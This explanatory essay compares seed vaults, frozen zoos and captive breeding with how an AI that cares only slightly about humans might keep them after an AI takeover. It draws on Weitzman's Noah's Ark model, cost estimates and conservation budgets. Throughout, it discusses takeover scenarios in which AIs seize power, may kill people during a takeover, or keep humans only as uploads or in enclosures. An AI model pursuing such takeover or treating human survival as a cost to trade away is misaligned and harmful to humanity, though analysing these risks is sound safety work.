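# Seed banks, frozen zoos and captive breeding as evidence of how an AI with a weak preference for humans might keep them

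## The comparison and the four claims it rests on

People can try to save a species from extinction by protecting its habitat or by keeping some of it elsewhere, as seeds in a vault, cells in a freezer or a small herd in a zoo. Some writers on the risks of advanced AI use these efforts to argue about how AI might treat humans. If AI systems one day held the power that humans hold now, and cared about humans roughly as much as most people care about a rare snail, then what people do for the snail might indicate what the AI systems would do for humans. Some of these writers find that reassuring, and others find it grim.

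Maize from the Mexican state of Morelos illustrates both ways of keeping. Over twelve days in December 1966 and January 1967, the researcher Ángel Kato collected 93 samples of local maize there from 66 farming families. The seed went to the germplasm bank of CIMMYT, an international centre for maize and wheat research in Mexico. CIMMYT's *Mexico sends seeds to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault* reports that the centre has since sent copies of 90% of its maize collection to the vault, which is on a Norwegian island in the Arctic, so the Morelos maize is probably there too. The Crop Trust's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault* describes each sample there as a sealed packet of three-ply foil, kept in a box on a shelf at −18 °C.

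Some of the Morelos families meanwhile went on planting. In 2017 researchers found them and collected 13 samples that matched samples in the bank. *Genetic diversity and selection signatures in maize landraces compared across 50 years* (McLean-Rodríguez, Costich and colleagues, 2021) compares the DNA of ten seedlings from each sample in both sets. The two sets were hard to tell apart, as whether a seedling came from the bank or a field explained only 0.7% of the genetic variance. The banked seed had slightly more variable sites (61,789 against 59,510). At eight places in the genome, though, the sets differed in a way that looks like selection in the fields, which fits what farmers told the researchers. After each harvest they pick out large, full ears, and in Ancho, the local maize used for a hominy soup called pozole, they favour wide kernels. McLean-Rodríguez and colleagues call the match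 suggestive, not proof. If they are right, the banked seed kept nearly everything that Kato collected but does not reflect farmers' later selection.

Pearl millet from Niger is a similar case, with drought rather than cooks driving the change. In *Selection for Earlier Flowering Crop Associated with Climatic Variations in the Sahel*, Vigouroux, Mariac and colleagues (2011) grew two collections of seed from the same 79 villages side by side, one gathered in 1976 and stored at 4 °C, the other gathered in 2003. The old seed germinated almost as well as the new (87.2% against 90.0%), and the two collections were equally diverse. But the 2003 plants flowered earlier, by a little over a day within the same variety from the same village, and the frequency of a gene variant linked to early flowering had risen from 9.9% to 18.3%. A village that lost its crop and got the 1976 seed back would have good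 millet, but it would be slightly less suited to the rain the village now gets.

Crop varieties can be lost from farmers' fields as well as from storage. Farmers in Morelos have given up an important share of some kinds of maize over the same fifty years. Many of the families were eager to have their relatives' seed back once they learned that the bank still had it, which is evidence against treating storage as simply the worse option.

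### Keeping a species in place, and keeping it elsewhere

Conservationists call the first approach in situ conservation, which means protecting a species where it lives, mainly by protecting its habitat. Ex situ conservation means keeping a species, or material from it, outside its habitat. Crops have no habitat in the ordinary sense, so *Article 2. Use of Terms* of the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main treaty on the subject, extends the definition of in situ conservation to crops kept in "the surroundings where they have developed their distinctive properties". Under that wording, maize growing in a Morelos field is conserved in situ, and seed stored in a foil packet is conserved ex situ.

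One form of ex situ conservation is the seed bank, a store of dried, cooled seeds from which people can grow the plants later. *Bring the captive closer to the wild*, a 2011 article by Pritchard, Fa and colleagues, puts the world's crop collections at over 6.1 million samples in 1,308 gene banks, up from half a million in fewer than ten in the 1970s. The Svalbard seed vault stores duplicates of samples from other banks, more than 1.4 million as of 2026. A frozen zoo stores animal cells, sperm, eggs or embryos in liquid nitrogen, at about −196 °C. The name comes from the San Diego collection, founded in 1975, which holds over 11,500 samples from more than 1,330 kinds of animal, according to San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance's *Frozen Zoo 50th Anniversary*.

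The remaining forms involve whole living organisms. Botanic gardens grow plants outside their native range or habitat. Around 2011, one international register listed 2,561 of these gardens, which together grew more than 80,000 species. Captive breeding means keeping and mating animals under human care to maintain a population, sometimes for later release. Zoos often call such a population an "assurance" against losing the wild one.

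Conservation practice groups seed banks, frozen zoos and captive breeding together. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which sets the field's standards, has one set of guidelines for ex situ work that covers both whole individuals and gametes, as CPSG's *IUCN SSC Ex Situ Guidelines* explains. But there is a large difference between keeping a captive deer, which eats, mates and ages, and keeping a frozen deer cell, which does none of this and will not develop unless someone with the right skills decides to start the process, usually with a living animal to carry the embryo. This difference is mostly technical for deer, but it would matter much more to people.

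The IUCN's Red List, the standard register of extinction risk, also has a category, extinct in the wild, for species that survive only in cultivation, in captivity or in a naturalised population well outside their past range. Père David's deer was in this category when the legal scholar Braverman (2014) wrote about it in *Captive for Life*. More than 2,000 of the deer were alive in reintroduced herds, but the herds were enclosed and managed. An IUCN official told Braverman that conservationists call a species in this position "not conserved", so keeping a population alive is not enough to meet the profession's own standard.

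### Caring a little

A preference is weak if its holder will spend only a very small share of its resources on it. Someone who gives ten dollars a year to save frogs has a weak preference about frogs. An AI system that controlled most of the world's economy and spent a ten-thousandth of it on humans might likewise have a weak preference about humans, even though that would be an enormous amount of money.

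Economists have a related idea called existence value, which is what people would pay for a thing to exist even if they never expect to use or see it. A person in Oslo who would pay to keep a Polynesian snail alive, with no plan to visit Polynesia, places existence value on the snail. The argument about AI depends on this motive, because it supposes an AI that wants humans to exist without needing them for anything. Crop seed banks, the best-known example of ex situ conservation, are a poor match for this motive. Governments and research centres bank crop seed mostly because they expect to use it. When Andean farmers brought potato seed to Svalbard in 2015, a UN official quoted by UN News (2015) spoke of developing "better, more resilient crops". The snails, which no one will ever eat or breed for profit, are closer to the AI case, and so are most of the animals in a frozen zoo.

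An AI might care about humans a little because of how it was trained. Language models learn from human writing, and developers then adjust them using human judgments about their answers. That writing is full of people who care about one another, and about whales and old churches, so a system might end training with a weak form of the same concern even if its developers failed to give it the aims they intended. The argument is usually about such a system after an AI takeover, in which AI systems have seized effectively all power against the wishes of humans. Without a takeover, humans would still have a large say in how they live.

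### The four claims

In its gloomier version the argument runs as follows.

1. Societies with modest concern for a species often buy ex situ conservation instead of protecting its habitat.
2. They do so because it is cheap.
3. What they keep this way loses much of what it had.
4. An AI with a weak preference for humans would choose likewise.

People tend to state these in one breath, but they need different evidence, and someone could accept the third while rejecting the first.

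The first claim depends on the word "instead". A seed bank or a captive herd doesn't by itself show that anyone chose it over protecting habitat. The habitat may already have gone, or a disease or an introduced predator may have made it deadly, leaving captivity as the last resort. Substitution means choosing ex situ conservation when habitat protection was available. Identifying it requires case histories detailed enough to show what the alternatives were at the time, and figures for how much money goes to each approach.

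The law is evidence against the claim that the world has a settled habit of buying storage in place of habitat. The preamble to the main biodiversity treaty, in the text published by the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity (2011), calls in situ conservation the "fundamental requirement", and Article 9 asks governments to take ex situ measures "predominantly for the purpose of complementing in-situ measures". Pritchard and colleagues found the same priority in funding, where the Global Environment Facility, then the largest source of international money for biodiversity, had no programme for ex situ work. Both points should be discounted somewhat. The treaty binds governments only "as far as possible and as appropriate", and a government can sign it and still drain a wetland. Pritchard and colleagues were arguing for more ex situ conservation, so they had a reason to stress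 its neglect. Even so, a world with that habit would be unlikely to put habitat first in its main treaty.

Cost figures can only partly support the second claim. They can show that a freezer costs less than a forest, but the claim is about why people chose the freezer. Supporting it also requires a record of their reasons, or a pattern of choices that low cost explains better than other motives do. There are many other possible motives, and one is insurance. In the Potato Park, a farming area in the Peruvian Andes, growers still plant their native potatoes and also send seed to Svalbard. In a 2011 Crop Trust press release, their spokesman Lino Mamani said that because of climate change, traditional methods could no longer guarantee the collection, and the vault would be a back-up. Guatemala's first deposit also seems to be insurance. AgroSpectrum India reported that it contained more than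 930 samples, many of which smallholders maintain themselves.

Zoos are an awkward case for the second claim too. Small threatened species breed faster than large ones and cost less to keep, so a zoo that wanted the most conservation for its money would mostly keep small species. Pritchard and colleagues compared the body sizes of endangered mammals and birds with those in American and European breeding programmes and found that the programmes favoured large, charismatic animals. Cost therefore doesn't seem to decide which species a zoo takes in, though it may well decide whether a species gets any help at all.

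The evidence for the third claim is biological and comes from germination tests, genetic comparisons, studies of captive behaviour and the fate of animals after release. The maize and the millet suggest that the claim needs splitting before anyone tests it. Both kinds of seed came through decades of storage with their genetic diversity almost intact, so on the plainest reading of "what it had" they lost very little. But they missed the change that went on outside, and they left behind things that were never in the seed, such as the harvest pile, the farmer's skill at picking good ears and the soup. Captive animals can lose more, since captivity has known effects on their form, physiology and behaviour. How much any of this counts as loss depends on what one wanted to keep. For humans, much of that lies outside the genome, including language, work, family and the running of one's own affairs.

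The fourth claim differs from the other three because there is no record of an AI deciding what to do with humanity. Researchers can test present-day language models' stated preferences, and their choices when choosing one thing means giving up another. The rest has to come from argument, and an inference from humans to AI needs its own defence. That defence has to show that whatever makes humans act as they do is also present in the AI, not only that both could be described as caring a little.

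This makes the second claim more important than it first appears. If people choose storage because their budget is too small for anything better, the same reason might apply to any agent whose budget is too small for the better option. If they choose it because breeders want access to seed or because visitors like large animals, there is little reason to expect an AI to do the same. The AI also may not care about humans in a way we would recognise. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes this objection in response to the hope that AIs might protect humans as conservationists protect nature, and adds that any wish to preserve humans would be mixed with whatever else the AI wanted.

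### The human counterparts

Each form of conservation has a rough human equivalent. The table lists these equivalents by how much of human life would continue, not by how likely they are.

| Human counterpart | Closest form of conservation | What would continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genetic data | Seed bank or frozen zoo | No one is alive; an AI could try to make new people from the record |
| Stored brain scans | Frozen zoo, but with a record of particular individuals | No one is conscious unless an AI runs the scans |
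| A small managed population | Captive breeding or a botanic garden | People live, with an AI in control of their numbers and surroundings |
| An Earth left alone | In situ conservation | Human societies go on where they are |

The comparisons in the first two rows are inexact. A frozen zoo holds living cells, whereas genetic data may be only a file of DNA sequences, which is further removed from a person than a frozen cell is from a deer. Brain scans have no parallel in conservation, since nobody has stored an animal's memories. An upload is a person's mind run as software from a scan of the brain. A scan that never runs is only a record, and philosophers disagree about whether running it would bring the person back or produce someone else with the same memories.

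The last row belongs in the list, though it isn't an ex situ form, because it is the option the other three would replace. The first claim can't be applied to humans without it. An AI that kept a few thousand people in an enclosure after the Earth had become uninhabitable for other reasons would be using the enclosure as a last resort. If it could have left the Earth alone but chose the enclosure anyway, it would be substituting the enclosure for the Earth.

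## Theory: when a small budget buys the cheapest form of preservation

Whether cheapness explains the choice of storage depends partly on what anyone with a small budget should buy, and economists have a standard model for that. In *The Noah's Ark Problem*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1998) asked which species Noah should take if his ark were too small for all of them. The size of the ark stands for a conservation budget, and boarding stands for any project that improves a species' chance of survival. Weitzman's example was habitat protection, so the model isn't specific to zoos.

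Noah gives each species a score and boards them from the highest score down until the money runs out:

R = (D + U) × ΔP / C

D is the species' distinctiveness, or how much it differs from its nearest relatives, which can be measured by how long ago they last shared an ancestor. U is whatever else people value about the species, including existence value. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019), an obituary post that explains the model, gives the cuteness of pandas and the usefulness of goats as examples. ΔP is how much the project raises the species' probability of survival, and C is the project's cost. The score is therefore the expected value saved per dollar.

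Three invented species show how it works.

| Species | D | U | ΔP | C ($ million) | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pond snail with a near-twin species | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Cave salamander with no close relatives | 8 | 1 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Popular crane with several close relatives | 2 | 10 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.3 |

Noah pays for the snail first, although he values it least, because a million dollars helps it so much. With $4 million he pays for the snail and the salamander and does nothing for the crane, which he values most. With $5 million he can also pay for a quarter of the crane's project.

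Humans would score badly on distinctiveness alone, since chimpanzees and bonobos are close relatives. An AI that ranked species this way would rank humans highly only if it placed a high value (U) on them or if keeping them took few resources.

### Full protection for some, none for others

Weitzman also proved that the best policy is to spend the whole budget on a favoured group of species, giving them as much protection as money can buy and leaving the rest with the minimum. At most one species gets an intermediate level of protection, like the crane with its quarter of a project.

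The reason is that related species share genes. Suppose two species have survival probabilities p₁ and p₂. The first has E₁ genes of its own, the second has E₂, and they share J. The shared genes survive unless both species die out, so the expected number of surviving genes is

E₁p₁ + E₂p₂ + J(p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂).

The result comes from the term −Jp₁p₂. The safer the first species is, the less anyone gains by rescuing the second, because the genes they share are already likely to survive. If each percentage point of survival has a constant price, the benefit follows a curve that sags in the middle as money moves from one species to the other, so the best choice is to spend as much as possible on one of them.

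Marginal Revolution gives an example in which one species has a 99% chance of survival, another has a 1% chance, and the same money would raise either chance by one percentage point. To save the most genes, the money should go to the safer species, although most people would probably help the one that is nearly gone. Suppose each species has 100 genes of its own and they share another 100. Helping the safer species saves 1.99 genes on average, one of its own and 0.99 of the shared ones, while helping the other saves only 1.01.

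By the same mathematics, an AI that cared a little about many things would do better to look after a few of them properly than to give each a token amount, and humans might or might not be among those few.

### What later economists objected to

Most of the later criticism concerns the assumption that each species' survival is independent of the others'. Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact*, note that the formula leaves out which species eat which. They consider it better suited to planning a gene bank or a zoo than to managing species in their habitats. In their version, protecting one species also changes the survival chances of others, which can reverse the ranking. For instance, if a predator scores slightly higher than its prey, Noah may still do better to protect the prey, since that helps both.

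Courtois and colleagues found that the all-or-nothing result survives this change as long as the effects between species are linear. Shamir (2011), in *An Interior Optimal Species Preservation Policy*, found that it can fail when one species cannot live without another. Her example is a pine threatened by fire and a mushroom that grows on its roots and is threatened by pickers. The expected value is p × (A + qE), where p is the pine's chance of survival, q is the mushroom's chance if the pine survives, A is the value of the pine and E is the extra value of the mushroom. Raising either chance makes it more valuable to raise the other, because money spent on stopping pickers is wasted if the forest burns, and saving the forest is worth more if the mushrooms are still in it. The best policy can then be to split the budget, in which case the pine gets more than half.

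Weitzman's proof relies on each extra point of survival probability costing the same as the last. Courtois and colleagues cite evidence from threatened Australian birds that the cost rises as a species becomes safer. If the first few points are cheap and the last few expensive for every species, a planner may do better to buy the cheap points for several species.

Other critics dispute what Noah should try to save. Perry (2010) argues in *The ecological importance of species and the Noah's Ark problem* that the ark should hold a working ecosystem, but that the standard approach fills it with charismatic and distinct species. Perry and Shankar add uncertainty about the future to the model in *The state-contingent approach to the Noah's Ark problem*. Their Noah prepares for bad outcomes, so he chooses species that whole ecosystems depend on and prioritizes the causes of decline over the symptoms.

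These objections apply much more strongly to habitats than to freezers, because frozen samples don't interact as living species do through predation or pollination. A planner who used Weitzman's formula unaltered would therefore tend to underestimate the benefits of habitat protection, since protecting one species' forest usually helps others that live there.

People don't reliably follow the formula's advice. According to Courtois and colleagues, it has changed how conservation money is allocated in New Zealand. But Schestag (2025), in *Who Should Have a Place on the Ark?*, observes that much of the effort goes to species that people see as "cute" or "dangerous". Weitzman and Andrew Metrick studied American conservation spending in the 1990s. *Noah's Ark in a Warming World*, by Moore, Stokes and colleagues, summarises their findings: both scientific considerations and people's fondness for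 certain species affected which ones got money.

### Choosing the form as well as the species

In Weitzman's model, Noah chooses which species to help, and each species has only one available project. The argument about AI instead concerns a choice between several ways of keeping the same thing. A later version of the model, the Generalized Noah's Ark Problem, covers this choice by giving each species several possible projects, each with its own cost and resulting chance of survival. *A Multivariate Complexity Analysis of the Generalized Noah's Ark Problem* (Komusiewicz and Schestag, 2023) studies how hard this version is to solve. It is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. That could be a problem for an agency with thousands of species to consider, but it hardly matters for a choice among three or four ways of keeping humans.

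A menu of options can change the outcome a good deal. In the earlier example, the $5 million budget paid for the snail, the salamander's cave and a quarter of the crane's project, for a total expected value of 3.1. Suppose Noah can also freeze salamander cells for $50,000, and that this raises the salamander's chance of survival by 0.15, against 0.2 for protecting the cave. If a frozen salamander counts as a surviving salamander, the freezer's score is 27, far higher than anything else on the list. Noah buys the freezer, drops the cave and spends the savings on the crane, which raises the total to about 3.5. This is substitution, because he could have afforded to protect the cave.

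But this result assumes that frozen cells count in full. If Noah thinks a frozen salamander is worth half as much as one in a cave, the freezer plan is worth only about 2.9 and he goes back to protecting the cave. With these numbers, he switches when that fraction is about two thirds. So even a very cheap freezer is the better choice only if Noah thinks that what comes out of it is nearly as good.

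Freezing is not always the better use of a conservation budget, either. Reist-Marti, Abdulai and Simianer (2006) modelled how to spend $1 million to $5 million, or an unlimited sum, on four kinds of conservation programme for 23 African cattle breeds over 50 years. Keeping the breeds in place was more efficient than freezing material from them or doing both. The in situ programmes gave breeders a say in decisions and part of the responsibility for the breed, which made the breeds less endangered. A companion paper, *Analysis of methods for efficient biodiversity conservation* (2006), agrees with Weitzman that it is best to fund only some of the breeds. These results come from a model of hypothetical programmes. Cattle also have owners who want to keep them for their own reasons, which lowers the cost of in situ conservation, whereas cave salamanders have no such owners. Humans would be more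 like the cattle in this respect, since they would do most of the work of keeping themselves alive.

### A rule for an agent without a budget

Noah has a fixed sum to spend. An AI that had taken over the world would have no such sum set aside for humans, and would have to decide how much of everything else to give up for them. A simple rule for this is that the agent picks the option with the largest value of

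w × V − c.

The weight w is the largest share of its resources that the agent would give up to satisfy the preference fully. V measures how fully an option satisfies the preference, from 0 to 1, and c is the share of the agent's resources that the option would use. Doing nothing scores zero, so the agent does nothing if every option scores below zero.

The person in the earlier example would give at most ten dollars a year to save frogs. Protecting their pond would satisfy her completely and costs eight dollars, which leaves her two dollars better off. A freezer would satisfy her 40%, which is worth four dollars to her, and costs one dollar. That leaves her three dollars better off, so she picks the freezer. If the pond cost three dollars, she would pick the pond, because it would leave her seven dollars better off. Her concern for frogs is equally weak in both cases, and the freezer is cheaper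 in both. Her choice changes because the pond costs seven dollars more than the freezer in the first case and only two dollars more in the second.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a 2025 Redwood Research essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that preserving the Earth would take less than one billionth of the resources an AI could eventually use. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth. If we treat his upper limit of a billionth as the actual share needed to preserve the Earth, the rule gives the following results.

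| Weight w | How much higher Earth's V must be than that of uploads | What the agent keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One millionth | About 0.001 | Earth, unless it sees almost no difference |
| One hundred-millionth | About 0.1 | Earth or uploads, depending on the difference |
| One ten-billionth | About 10, which is impossible | Uploads, if their V is above 0.01 |
| One ten-trillionth | No gap is enough | Nothing |

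The figures in the middle column are the difference in price divided by the weight. The Earth costs about a billionth more than uploads, so at a weight of one millionth, it has to be better by only a thousandth of the full scale for the agent to choose it. At one ten-billionth, the agent wouldn't pay for the Earth even if it considered the Earth perfect and uploads nearly worthless. At one ten-trillionth, even uploads cost ten times the most it would pay.

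The weights are illustrative, since nobody knows what weight a future AI would put on humans, and the costs are one person's guesses. But the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. An agent with a weak preference buys the cheapest form only if the price differences are large compared with the weight it puts on humans, or if it sees little difference between the forms. With Greenblatt's prices, the first condition is certain to hold only at weights below about a billionth. The weight for an AI willing to spend a ten-thousandth of its resources on humans is a hundred thousand times higher.

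The second condition can hold at any weight. If an AI wanted only the information in human brains, an upload that it never ran might satisfy it as fully as a living city, and it would choose the upload however much it cared. V measures what satisfies the agent, which may differ a lot from what the people concerned want. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person would object to it on reflection, but the AI might not. Weitzman made a similar point about species in *What to preserve*, calling the problem of preserving diversity "ill defined" until someone specifies how to value diversity. People who argue about AI often compare the resources each option needs in some detail but leave V vague.

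An AI could also boil the oceans but keep humans alive in a shelter, which Greenblatt expects would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth and more than uploads. He doesn't give a separate estimate for it. If the shelter took one hundred-billionth of the AI's resources, an AI with a weight of one ten-billionth would choose it over uploads as long as the shelter's V was more than 0.09 higher. So even an AI whose weight is too small for it to preserve the Earth might keep living people rather than uploads, though they would live in something like a zoo.

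### Where the cost guesses come from

Greenblatt guesses that sparing the whole planet would take few of the AI's resources because it would delay the AI only briefly. He assumes that the AI wants to expand its industry as fast as possible, first on Earth and then through space. Left unchecked, that industry would kill humans as a by-product, perhaps by overheating the oceans or by taking the planet apart for material. He thinks that holding back enough to keep people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

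A late start loses some resources because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. If the reachable resources shrink over something like ten billion years, a month's delay loses roughly one part in a hundred billion of them and a year's delay about one part in ten billion, both under Greenblatt's bound.

In an earlier online exchange, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a similar figure, guessing that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing humans. He too based this mostly on how long the AI would have to slow its growth to keep the Earth livable, which he put closer to a month than a year. The energy in living things would add very little. The two estimates share most of their reasoning, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right.

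Christiano also put a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year, which would make a billionth about $100,000 a year. American federal and state agencies spent about $4.5 billion on a single species, the Chinook salmon, between 1993 and 2016, according to figures from Moore and colleagues. That is roughly $190 million a year, or nearly two thousand times as much as a billionth. Chinook are valuable to fishing, so not all of this spending was disinterested, and a share of one year's income is not the same as a share of all future resources. Still, if the guesses are anywhere near right, habitat would be far cheaper for an AI than it has been for people. Human choices made under much higher relative prices would then be a poor guide to what an AI would choose.

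The guesses could also be badly wrong. Greenblatt raises the possibility of an impatient AI, which cares much more about what it has soon than about what it has in a billion years. Such an AI might lose far more than a millionth of what it wants by waiting a month. He and Christiano also worry about competition. If several AIs are racing to expand, a delay of a few days hardly changes the total they can gain, but the slower one could lose much of its share. Suppose one of them would have to give up a thousandth of what it could win to protect the Earth. If it gave humans a weight of one millionth, it would refuse, though it would have given up a billionth. It might still scan people's brains if that didn't slow it down. A race could therefore lead to the outcome that the gloomier writers expect, in which AIs with a weak preference for humans only store them, even if no AI cares less about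 humans than before.

The rule also applies only once an AI is secure. Greenblatt notes that a very small concern for humans would be unlikely to stop an AI from killing many people during a takeover if doing so improved its chance of winning.

### The cost of paying attention

The costs discussed so far cover only the option itself. Someone also has to notice the option, compare it with others and arrange it, and for very small projects this work can cost more than the project. A company might be willing to pay fifty dollars to save a rare moss in its car park, but never do so because nobody holds a meeting to propose it. Greenblatt says that human organisations "basically never do a good job" on tiny, cheap priorities that differ from the rest of their work.

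In the rule, attention uses a fixed amount of resources for any option except doing nothing. This amount is the same for the Earth and for uploads, so it doesn't affect the choice between them, but it can rule out both. If attention uses a billionth of all resources, an agent with a weight of one ten-billionth keeps nothing, even though uploads alone would have needed much less than it was willing to spend.

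A fixed cost also weakens the case for storage more than the case for the Earth. Suppose an agent gives the Earth a V of 1 and uploads a V of 0.5. Without an attention cost, it chooses uploads at all weights between about two trillionths and two billionths. With an attention cost of a billionth, that range disappears. Any agent that cares enough to act at all keeps the Earth, and the others do nothing. This holds only if the agent considers uploads clearly worse than the Earth. If it gives them a V of 0.9, it still chooses them at some weights.

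Nobody has a good estimate of how much attending to humans would burden an AI. Greenblatt thinks AIs already running a vast industrial expansion might be better placed than human organisations to handle small side projects. He considers it plausible but unlikely that they would care slightly about humans and never act on it.

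## What storage, captivity and habitat protection cost, and where the money goes

Nobody knows what it would cost an AI to keep humans, but people have long paid to keep other species, and some publish their accounts. The best-known price is that of the Svalbard vault, which reportedly cost 45 million Norwegian kroner to build, about 2.4 million a year to run as of 2019, and about 100 million to repair after its entrance leaked. The Norwegian government's *The government proposes to allocate 100 million NOK to upgrade the Svalbard* (2018) converts the 100 million to $12.7 million, and at that rate the vault cost less than $6 million to build. Other Norwegian government papers give much higher figures for both upkeep and repair.

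The Norwegian government's *Svalbardbudsjettet* (2025), the budget proposal for the archipelago, gives the vault 12.6 million kroner for 2026, up from 11.9 million in the 2024 accounts and 12.2 million in the 2025 budget. That is about five times the reported upkeep. Rent may explain much of the gap. Statsbygg, the state's property agency, manages the vault under a scheme in which government bodies pay rent that covers a return on the money invested in their buildings as well as running costs. If the 12.6 million includes such a rent, it already contains part of the 45 million building cost, and adding the two would count that part twice. Even 12.6 million is small by local standards, since the same budget proposes 18.9 million kroner for the Svalbard Museum and 134 million for cleaning up after a coal company.

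The 100 million for repairs was only the first year's funding. *Innstilling fra kommunal- og forvaltningskomiteen om Endringer i statsbudsjettet 2018*, a Norwegian parliamentary committee paper, gives an expected cost of 155.8 million and a ceiling of 202.95 million. The ground around the fifty-metre entrance tunnel had not frozen as planned, because of warming and heavier precipitation, and engineers found that the tunnel was cracked and overloaded. Statsbygg replaced it with a watertight concrete tunnel and moved heat-producing machines into a separate building. In High North News' *Svalbard Seed Vault Reparations Nearly Complete*, a Statsbygg spokesperson said the work had run about 20 million over an estimate of 100 million, which is hard to reconcile with the parliamentary figures unless it covers only part of the work. Even at 120 million, repairing the eleven-year-old vault cost more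 than two and a half times as much as building it reportedly did.

By June 2026 the vault held 1,401,285 samples, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026). Dividing the yearly cost by that number gives the yearly cost per sample.

| Basis | Kroner per sample per year |
| --- | --- |
| Reported upkeep in 2019, samples held at the end of 2019 | 2.4 |
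| State budget for 2026, samples held in June 2026 | 9.0 |
| State budget for 2026, if the vault were full (4.5 million samples) | 2.8 |

Nine kroner is a little under a dollar. The last row assumes that filling the empty shelves would add no cost. That is roughly right for the building, but staff costs would rise.

The state budget also leaves out some of what the vault's partners pay. NordGen, the Nordic gene bank that handles the seed, spent 3.8 million Swedish kronor (about €350,000) on this work in 2025, according to its *Annual Progress Report 2025*. The ministry covered a little under half, the Crop Trust paid most of the rest, and a reserve fund made up the shortfall. Adding the partners' contributions brings the cost to about ten kroner per sample. NordGen spent only about 101,000 kronor on handling the boxes on Svalbard, compared with about 682,000 on the vault's advisory panel,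 including its travel and meetings.

### The seed banks behind the vault

Ten kroner pays for shelf space and some administration, but not for the originals that the packets duplicate. According to the Crop Trust, a deposit must come from an established long-term collection that has another backup elsewhere, and the original must remain available to breeders and researchers. More than 850 working gene banks hold such collections, and they bear most of the cost.

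Seed ages even in a freezer, so a bank has to sprout a few seeds from each sample from time to time to check that the rest are alive. When too few sprout, or when breeders have used most of the packet, the bank sows what is left, raises the plants to maturity, then harvests, dries and packs the new seed. Some crops also have to be grown away from neighbouring fields so that the varieties don't cross. This takes land and skilled people, and the bank has to repeat it for every sample for as long as it keeps the collection.

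Many seed banks can't afford to produce, pack and ship seed on the scale that Svalbard requires. NordGen notes that banks with limited resources depend on outside support for this work, and that new depositors arrive in waves when a donor pays. Svalbard gained 38 new depositors between 2023 and 2025, when several donor-funded projects were running. One, funded by Norway, had helped 29 institutions in 24 countries deposit almost 24,000 samples by the end of 2024. A bank that needs help to pay for a few hundred packets presumably struggles to maintain its whole collection.

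Using the backup costs money too. ICARDA, an agricultural research centre that lost access to its gene bank near Aleppo during the Syrian war, withdrew over 116,000 samples between 2015 and 2019. It had to grow them in Lebanon and Morocco to rebuild its working collection and return fresh duplicates to the vault. NordGen also warns that the vault's own older samples will eventually need replacing and that donors should set money aside for this. The cost per sample in the table includes none of this growing, so it covers only part of the cost of keeping a crop.

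The vault also stores mainly crop seed, not seed from wild plants. Its stated purpose is to secure plant diversity "of importance to humanity", and seed that isn't for food or agriculture needs special permission from the ministry. The ministry has given permission for a collection of wild orchids from Myanmar and some of Svalbard's own wild flowers. Svalbard's low costs are no guide to what institutions that bank wild species spend, such as the Millennium Seed Bank at Kew in Britain. Those institutions have to find and collect each species first, and often work out how to germinate it, whereas Svalbard receives crop seed from people who have already done that work.

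### Animals cost more than packets

Captive animals cost more to keep than stored seeds. Barley seed needs only cold and dryness for decades, but a captive deer needs food, space, keepers and a vet, and the hundredth deer needs nearly as much as the first. These costs recur every year for as long as the programme lasts. A frozen zoo's costs fall in between. Its samples need no food, but liquid nitrogen boils off, so someone has to keep refilling the tanks, and there is no permafrost to keep the samples cold if the refilling stops.

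The cost of keeping animals in captivity depends heavily on their size, since a hundred bison need far more space than a hundred frogs. In 1996, Andrew Balmford and colleagues worked out how the cost for a mammal or bird changes with its body mass, and planners still use the relation. Staerk, Colchero and colleagues (2024) used it in *A decision framework to integrate in-situ and ex-situ management for species* to estimate the cost of captive populations of 100 animals for species in the European Union. For reptiles and amphibians, they took costs from an international plan for saving amphibians.

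So whether captivity is the cheap option depends on the species. This is most plausible for frogs, snails and other small animals that need little room, and least plausible for the large mammals that zoos like to keep. Humans are large mammals that mature slowly and live a long time, so a managed human population would be one of the expensive cases. The low figures in Greenblatt's estimates are for uploads, which are more like stored seeds than a captive herd.

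### What a square kilometre costs

Protecting habitat has two costs. One is managing the land, which can mean paying wardens, removing invasive plants or keeping the water level right. The other is the income that someone would otherwise have earned from the land.

Staerk and colleagues use an average management cost of €58.56 per hectare per year across the EU, or €5,856 per square kilometre, which includes the cost of controlling nitrogen. At that price, Norway's yearly budget for the vault would pay to manage somewhat under 200 square kilometres of European countryside, a square about 14 kilometres on each side, with nothing left to buy the land. Closing the vault to pay for habitat would therefore achieve very little, and the vault is cheap enough to fund alongside almost any habitat policy.

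Protection costs far less in most of the world. In *Economic Reasons for Conserving Wild Nature* (2002), Balmford, Bruner and colleagues estimated that the world spent about $6.5 billion a year on nature reserves, in 2000 prices. Reserves then covered about 7.9% of the land and 0.5% of the sea, or about 13.6 million square kilometres, so spending averaged roughly $480 per square kilometre. The United States alone accounted for half the spending, which makes the average a poor guide to spending elsewhere. The average was low partly because of low prices and partly because many reserves received too little money to meet their basic management objectives.

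Balmford and colleagues then estimated the cost of an adequate reserve network. Managing the existing land reserves properly and expanding them to about 15% of each region would cost $20 billion to $28 billion a year, or around $900 to $1,250 per square kilometre. This includes payments to people who lost income because of the reserves. Protecting 30% of the sea would cost at most about $23 billion a year to run, plus $6 billion a year for thirty years to set up.

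The second cost, the income that someone gives up, usually decides what happens to the land. Balmford and colleagues went through more than 300 studies and found only five that properly compared intact and converted habitat, counting the benefits to the public as well as to the owner. In all five, the intact habitat was worth more. A hectare of Thai mangrove was worth about $60,400 intact and $16,700 as a shrimp farm. But most of the mangrove's value was in storm protection, timber and offshore fishing, which benefited other people, while the profit from shrimp went to the farmer. In one of Canada's best farming districts, draining a marsh paid the owner largely because the government subsidised the drainage. Plantations on Mount Cameroon would have lost money without tax breaks and subsidies.

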